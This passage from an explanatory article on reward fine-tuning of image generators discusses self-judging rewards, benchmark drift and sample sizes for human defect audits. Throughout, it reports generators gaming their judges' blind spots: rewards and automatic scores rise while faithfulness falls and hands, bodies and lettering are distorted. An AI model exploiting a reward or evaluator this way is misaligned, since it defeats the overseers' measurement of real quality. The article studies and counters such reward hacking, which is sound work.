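| Qwen2.5-VL-7B only | All | 0.560 | 79.0 | 10.38 |

The outside scorers helped less when they rated every picture and replaced the self-judge completely. The average score they gave rose by 1.39, compared with 0.12 in the simplest 1-in-16 version, but GenEval rose by only 2 points. This resembles the earlier experiments with preference scorers, where the reward improved much more than the pictures did. Using outside scores sparingly seems to give the generator less opportunity to exploit them.

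The repair also worked on Show-o2, a different unified model that starts at 0.730 on GenEval. Its score fell to 0.694 with the fixed judge alone and rose to 0.792 with the full repair.

There is less human evidence for the repair than for the damage. The raters compared the fully repaired Scale-RAE with the version trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and favored the repaired one in 61.1% of decided judgments on faithfulness (95% interval 51.7–70.3%). They never compared it with the untuned generator, so the claim that it beats the untuned generator rests on automatic scores. Across the three blind comparisons, GenEval scores matched the raters' majority in 70% of the decided pairs that GenEval did not score as ties, and DPG-Bench scores did so in 75% of the pairs that DPG-Bench did not score as ties.

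### Judges that did improve the generator

Training on a fixed judge doesn't have to make pictures less faithful to their prompts. GenEval fell by 7.6 points under the frozen self-judge but rose from 0.495 to 0.560 when a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was the judge. The training method was the same, and both judges answered the same kind of question about whether a picture matched its prompt.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is small compared with the judges in the FOCUS test, where even the leading models missed many subtle errors. It could still improve Scale-RAE, probably because the untuned generator failed about half of GenEval and many of its errors were obvious.

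The comparison doesn't show why this judge did better than the self-judge. This judge has more parameters and different training, and it reads the finished picture instead of the features. The last difference might matter a great deal, because if a feature raises the "Yes" score but disappears when the decoder renders the picture, the generator can earn reward for something no viewer will see. Converting the finished picture back into features and scoring it again would test this.

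A model can also improve by judging its own images. Huang and colleagues trained the unified model BAGEL with several rewards, including one based on the probability its own understanding branch assigned to the prompt, given the image.

| Reward for BAGEL | GenEval |
| --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 84.0 |
| Probability of the prompt | 89.5 |
| Probability of "yes" | 83.1 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 |

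The "yes" reward did slightly worse than no training, which is consistent with Chen and Pan's result, and the rating reward did much worse. Rewarding the probability of the prompt may have worked better because every word affects the score. A cat facing the viewer can resemble the prompt closely enough for a "yes" but still make the word "window" less probable.

However, the better reward for training may not be better for choosing pictures. When Tong and colleagues used a related measure, the model's confidence in each word of the prompt, to choose 4 pictures out of 32, the GenEval score was only 60.0, compared with 64.3 for the "Yes" score. This may be because a judge's mistakes have less effect on a choice among a few dozen pictures than on training, where thousands of updates can steer the generator toward those mistakes. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used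 different models.

Huang and colleagues attribute BAGEL's success to the close match between judge and generator. BAGEL's final GenEval score was higher when it judged its own images than when Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger outside model, judged them. Chen and Pan's results instead favor independent judges. Both findings could be right if a closely matched judge interprets the generator's pictures better but is also more likely to make the same mistakes.

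Other self-judging methods change the reward or its timing. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) also uses a word-by-word reward from the model's own understanding. *SRUM* (2025) has the model draw and score its pictures before training starts, so, as with GDRO's fixed set of pictures, the generator can't search for new ways to raise the score during training. Chen and Pan note that such staged methods avoid the problem of a judge that changes during training, but don't test whether a frozen judge stays accurate as the generator changes.

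### Were the errors sought or tolerated?

Chen and Pan describe the frozen-judge result as exploitation of the judge's blind spots. Their main criterion was a drop of more than 4 points on GenEval while the judge stayed frozen. Such a drop shows that errors became more common, and the control runs make it likely that the "Yes" reward caused the increase. But active exploitation would require the errors themselves to raise the score, and the drop doesn't show that they did.

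In the cat example, the cat's turn toward the viewer was an error, but it may well have raised the score, because a clearly visible face could make the picture a more obvious match for the word "cat". For other pictures, the judge may have given higher scores to simpler compositions, which tend to lose the requested relation between two objects. Defects spread with busy scenes in the same way when the judge did not penalize the defects.

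The judge doesn't seem to have favored errors in general. It scored the good picture higher in 81% of the fixed pairs, and its agreement with the outside scorers was still slightly positive at the end of training. A general preference for errors should have made that agreement negative. But training gives extra weight to the highest-scoring pictures, so a few flawed pictures with very high scores could still make the generator much worse.

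The sparse outside scores worked, which also suggests that any reward for the errors was usually small. Suppose the self-judge gives one kind of flawed picture an average advantage of +a, and the outside scorers give it −b. If the outside scorers rate a random 1 in 16 of these pictures and the self-judge rates the rest, the average advantage is (−b + 15a)/16, which is negative only if b is more than 15 times a. Outside scores this sparse can easily discourage an error that the self-judge merely tolerates, for which a is close to zero, but discouraging one that it strongly rewards would be difficult.

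This calculation is rough, because the controller doesn't choose pictures at random. But random selection within the steps it chose lowered GenEval by only 1.3 points, so careful selection can't account for most of the recovery. For individual errors, the direct test would again be to have the frozen judge score matched pictures, such as the same cat facing the window and facing the viewer.

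## What a periodic human audit has to measure

Chen and Pan's blind raters compared finished models with the untuned generator. The comparison showed a loss of faithfulness, but not when it began or which defects had become more common. To find out whether a defect persists or spreads, people have to label it in images generated before training and at several points during it.

### Choosing the pictures

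The audit should use the untuned generator as its baseline. Comparing two tuned generators can show which is better, but not whether both draw more malformed hands than the original did.

The audit should test every checkpoint with the same prompts and the same starting noise. Some prompts should ask for hands, exact numbers or lettering, and others should leave the scene open, because training can add unrequested people and clutter. One picture is enough for most prompts, but a few need several from different seeds. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that a generator tuned on PickScore produced nearly identical faces from different seeds, which an audit with one picture per prompt would miss.

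Defects can also come and go during a run, as in the invented turtle example. Sample pictures from Wang, Liang and colleagues show a similar change in a real run that rewarded correct lettering. The text took up more and more of the picture, and quality fell rapidly from around the middle of the run. A single check at the end would reveal the damage but not the last good checkpoint.

Raters should see the pictures in random order without knowing which checkpoint produced them. Each session should include some pictures from the untuned generator. Otherwise, if raters become stricter over the months, defects will seem to increase even if the generator hasn't changed.

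### Separate labels for separate defects

| Label | What the rater records | Pictures it applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count | Number of each object, before seeing the prompt | Those whose prompt gives a number |
| Hands | Number of hands in view, and how many are malformed | Those with a hand in view, and also all pictures |
| Lettering | The text as it appears, and any malformed letters | Those whose prompt asks for text, and those with unrequested text |
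| Structure | Any other distorted, duplicated, fused or impossible part | All |

A fifth box for "anything else wrong" is worth adding, because none of the four labels covers identical faces.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (*GenEval 2*, 2025) asked raters whether each picture matched its prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed. They needed only the first answer for their analysis, but asked the second question to help raters keep the two judgments apart.

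A single question about overall preference combines every aspect of quality, so it can hide a defect that is getting worse. Suppose people compare each checkpoint's pictures with those of the untuned generator, and prefer the tuned picture 62% of the time if its hands are sound and 45% of the time if one is malformed. If the share of tuned pictures with malformed hands rises from 20% to 25% between two checkpoints, the overall win rate falls only from 58.6% to 57.8%, and detecting that fall would take more than 50,000 comparisons per checkpoint. If better lighting at the later checkpoint also raised the 62% and 45% rates by two points each, the overall rate would rise even though more pictures had malformed hands.

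### How many pictures

Let p0 be the defect rate before training and p1 the rate after. The number of pictures needed at each checkpoint is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)².

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the given size. For a rise from 20% to 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 pictures.

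| Change in defect rate | Pictures per checkpoint |
| --- | --- |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |

With 100 pictures per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, more than the 5-point rise, so the test would detect that rise about one time in seven. An audit of this size can reliably detect only much larger changes, such as a jump from 20% to 38%.

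Generating the before and after pictures from the same noise can reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose 10% of the matched pairs have the defect only after training and 5% have it only before. The rise is still 5 points, but about 460 pairs are enough because most pairs haven't changed. This advantage shrinks as training makes the matched pictures less alike, so it is safer to plan for 1,100.

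Drawing many pictures from a few prompts reduces the effective sample size. If changes in pictures for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,100 pictures, 10 for each of 110 prompts, provide only about as much information as 580 independent ones.

### Results by scene type

The overall defect rate in the street-scene example rose from 20% to 25% only because busy scenes became more common. An audit has to record the scene type to detect this, so raters should also note how many people are in each picture and how crowded it is.

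Auditors can then calculate what the overall rate would be if the mix of scenes had not changed, which in this example is still 20%. Both figures matter because users get defects in 25% of their pictures, but the increase comes from the judge favoring crowds, which a better hand detector would address only indirectly.

Splitting the results requires a larger sample. With 1,100 pictures per checkpoint, the example has 550 busy scenes before training and 825 after. If the rate within busy scenes had really risen from 30% to 35%, the audit would detect it only about half the time. For 80% power, it would need about 1,370 busy scenes at each checkpoint.

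### Repeated tests, rater errors and cost

Testing four labels at five checkpoints makes 20 comparisons with the baseline. At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if nothing had changed and the tests were independent. Dividing the threshold by 20 removes most of this risk but nearly doubles the sample needed, to about 2,100 pictures per checkpoint. An audit may need fewer pictures if it treats the first alarm as provisional and tests that label again on new prompts.

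Raters also make mistakes. Suppose a rater notices 80% of real defects and wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures. A true rise in the defect rate from 20% to 25% then appears as 20% to 23.75%, and detecting it takes about 1,900 pictures instead of 1,100. A majority vote of three such raters, with independent errors, reduces this to about 1,300 pictures but requires 3,900 judgments, about twice as many as with single raters. Since human judgments cost more than generating pictures, it is usually better to have one person label each picture and use several raters on a subset to measure agreement.

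Kamath and colleagues had three people rate every picture for the original GenEval prompts, and the three were unanimous on 85.1%. For the new benchmark, raters were unanimous on 91% of 200 pilot items, so one person rated each picture in the main study. Human checks can also be quite repeatable. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, two checks of pictures from the same tuned generator found 68.1% and 67.1% correct.

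Rating rules should be clear and shouldn't change during the audit. For the human evaluation in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), raters first agreed on criteria using reference examples, and the researchers cross-checked labels to resolve inconsistencies. They also refined the guidelines as the evaluation went on. Refining them is reasonable for a single comparison, but in a periodic audit, the effect of a new rule could be mistaken for a change in the generator. If the rules have to change, raters should label the baseline pictures again. Auditors should also publish the rules and the level of agreement among raters, since *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found problems with reliability and transparency in the earlier human evaluations it surveyed.

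Auditing a baseline and five checkpoints with 1,900 pictures each means labeling 11,400 pictures, which would take 95 hours at 30 seconds per picture. That is a serious expense for a small research group, but 11,400 judgments is about half the number that Kamath and colleagues collected for their GenEval study.

### A "gold score" that went up as bodies got worse

Automatic scorers are much cheaper than human audits, and *GRPO-Guard* shows how far they can replace them. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO's clipping rule, which is meant to limit each training update, hardly ever limited updates toward high-scoring pictures, so they changed the rule to correct the imbalance. To check for damage, they used a "gold score", the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward after dividing each by its value for the untuned generator.

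These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Training reward | Reward before and after Flow-GRPO | Gold score, Flow-GRPO | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object detector (GenEval) | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Correct lettering | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 21.5 to 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The gold score was useful in the first two rows, where it fell as the reward rose and the sample pictures got worse. But in the PickScore run it rose by 16%, even though the researchers report severely distorted body proportions as well as the near-identical faces. An auditor who relied on the gold score would have judged this the most successful of the three Flow-GRPO runs.

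This is less surprising because HPS was close to chance on Hong and colleagues' flawed pairs, and the other two scorers were only moderately accurate. All three respond to general appeal, which PickScore also rewards. About two thirds of the 16% rise comes from ImageReward, for which percentage gains mean little, as in the ImageDoctor comparison.

According to the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, people compared 100 pairs on each of the detector and lettering tasks, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard to the baseline methods for image quality and overall quality. This agrees with the gold scores. But there was no human comparison for the PickScore task, where the gold score conflicted with the visible defects.

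The raters also compared only tuned generators, so they could correctly prefer GRPO-Guard to Flow-GRPO even if both methods had made the pictures worse. On the detector task, GRPO-Guard's gold score of 0.89 is better than Flow-GRPO's but 11% below the untuned generator's. One hundred pairs are enough to establish a strong preference but far too few to detect a 5-point rise in distorted bodies.

### Benchmarks that stop agreeing with people

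An automatic benchmark can agree well with people at first and then become less accurate as generators change. When *GenEval* came out in 2023, its detector-based verdicts matched human judgments 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of human raters.

Kamath and colleagues checked it again with pictures from eight generators. These are the results for seven of them, using the original prompts:

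| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. It also ranked Gemini below BAGEL and Qwen-Image, although people scored Gemini highest. One cause is that GenEval's detector learned from a fixed collection of photographs. In one example, it missed a dining table, apparently because the table didn't look like those in its training photographs.

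Vision-language judges have the same problem. Kamath and colleagues tested three successive Qwen models with VQAScore, which scores a picture by the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it shows the prompt. Each model agreed well with people on generators released before it and less well on later ones. Asking a separate question about each element of the prompt reduced the decline. Even so, this method gave Gemini 44.6 and Qwen-Image 33.8 for getting whole prompts right, while people gave them 31.0 and 26.8. The method put the two generators 10.8 points apart, more than double the 4.2-point gap in the human scores.

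These comparisons involve different generators released over several years, so they don't show how much a benchmark drifts within one training run. But reward fine-tuning also changes what pictures look like, and Chen and Pan's frozen judge lost most of its agreement with outside scorers in a single run. A benchmark's error could easily change by 5 points between checkpoints, which would hide the rise the audit is meant to detect or be mistaken for it.

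Other failures are more basic. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of the evaluator EvalMuse having trouble counting, even though its training included 40,000 human-annotated ratings. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* reports a bug in the GenEval reward code that Flow-GRPO uses for training. The code swaps each picture's red and blue channels before the detector receives it. The detector may still recognize most objects by shape, but any evaluation that reuses the code will repeat the mistake.

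### What developers check

The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* says that people who compared pairs of pictures for the reward data also marked distorted text and distorted human figures. A separate reward for portraits checks for incorrect finger counts. However, these labels and checks help to build the reward, and the headline results for the tuned generator are a benchmark score and a gain of 78 Elo points in an arena where people vote between pictures. On the usual Elo scale, that gain means winning about 61% of comparisons with the untuned version, which is a poor measure of how often the generator draws the wrong number of fingers.

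*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, from the company that runs the Arena leaderboard, reports that during reward fine-tuning, some reward models encouraged garbled text that nobody had requested, and pictures tended to become too photorealistic even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. Such observations can identify problems worth fixing, but measuring how fast a problem is growing requires counting defects in comparable samples.

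The most regular check, in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), was automatic. In every training round, a vision-language model answered four yes-or-no questions about each of 400 pictures, to measure visual styles that the prompts hadn't requested. Checking every round is right for an audit, and 400 pictures are enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 28% in a style's frequency. But the questions concern style rather than structure, and the model answering them may have blind spots.

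None of these results tracks human-measured defect rates across successive checkpoints. The human comparisons in *GRPO-Guard* and in Chen and Pan's study also used models that had already been tuned. Developers may run periodic audits internally without publishing them.

### What to do about a rising defect

The quickest response is to stop training and return to the last checkpoint before the rise. This gives up some of the reward's benefits, and it doesn't help with defects that the untuned generator already had.

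Another response is to add a reward that detects the defect. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) does this for structural distortions, with an evaluator that draws boxes around the anomalies so that training can penalize those areas. The penalty can be small if the defect doesn't lower the original judge's score, but it has to be larger if the defect raises it.

The Arena researchers used a veto instead. When a detector finds garbled text, the program sets any above-average preference score for that picture to zero and leaves below-average scores unchanged. Pictures get no bonus for passing the detector, so the generator can't raise its reward that way alone. However, the veto applies only to the preference score, so a picture with garbled text can still score above average overall if it matches the rest of the prompt well.

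Developers can also relabel the judge's training data, especially if the original rules put prompt match ahead of anatomy, as they did for the Qwen pairs. The new labels should cover images from recent checkpoints, because the defects that remain may look different from those in the original data.

The last option is to change the judge. A new judge should first pass a test like Khan and colleagues' FOCUS benchmark, but with pairs of pictures that come from the current generator and contain the defect the audit found. A good result on other kinds of error isn't enough, as the comparison of FOCUS with SalArt-VQA showed.

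### Keeping the audit set out of training

None of the audit's prompts, pictures or labels should go into training the generator or its judge. If the generator trains on the audit prompts, it can improve on those prompts while still drawing malformed hands for other prompts. If the judge trains on the audit labels, the audit is no longer an independent check on what the judge misses. Developers can use the findings to decide which new examples to collect, but those examples should come from different prompts.

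Using an audit to choose a checkpoint makes the chosen checkpoint's result too favorable. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true defect rate of 20%, and developers release the one with the lowest measured rate. On average, that measured rate will be nearly 5 points too low with 100 independent pictures per checkpoint, and about 1.4 points too low with 1,100. A second set of prompts, kept unused until after the choice, gives an estimate without this bias.
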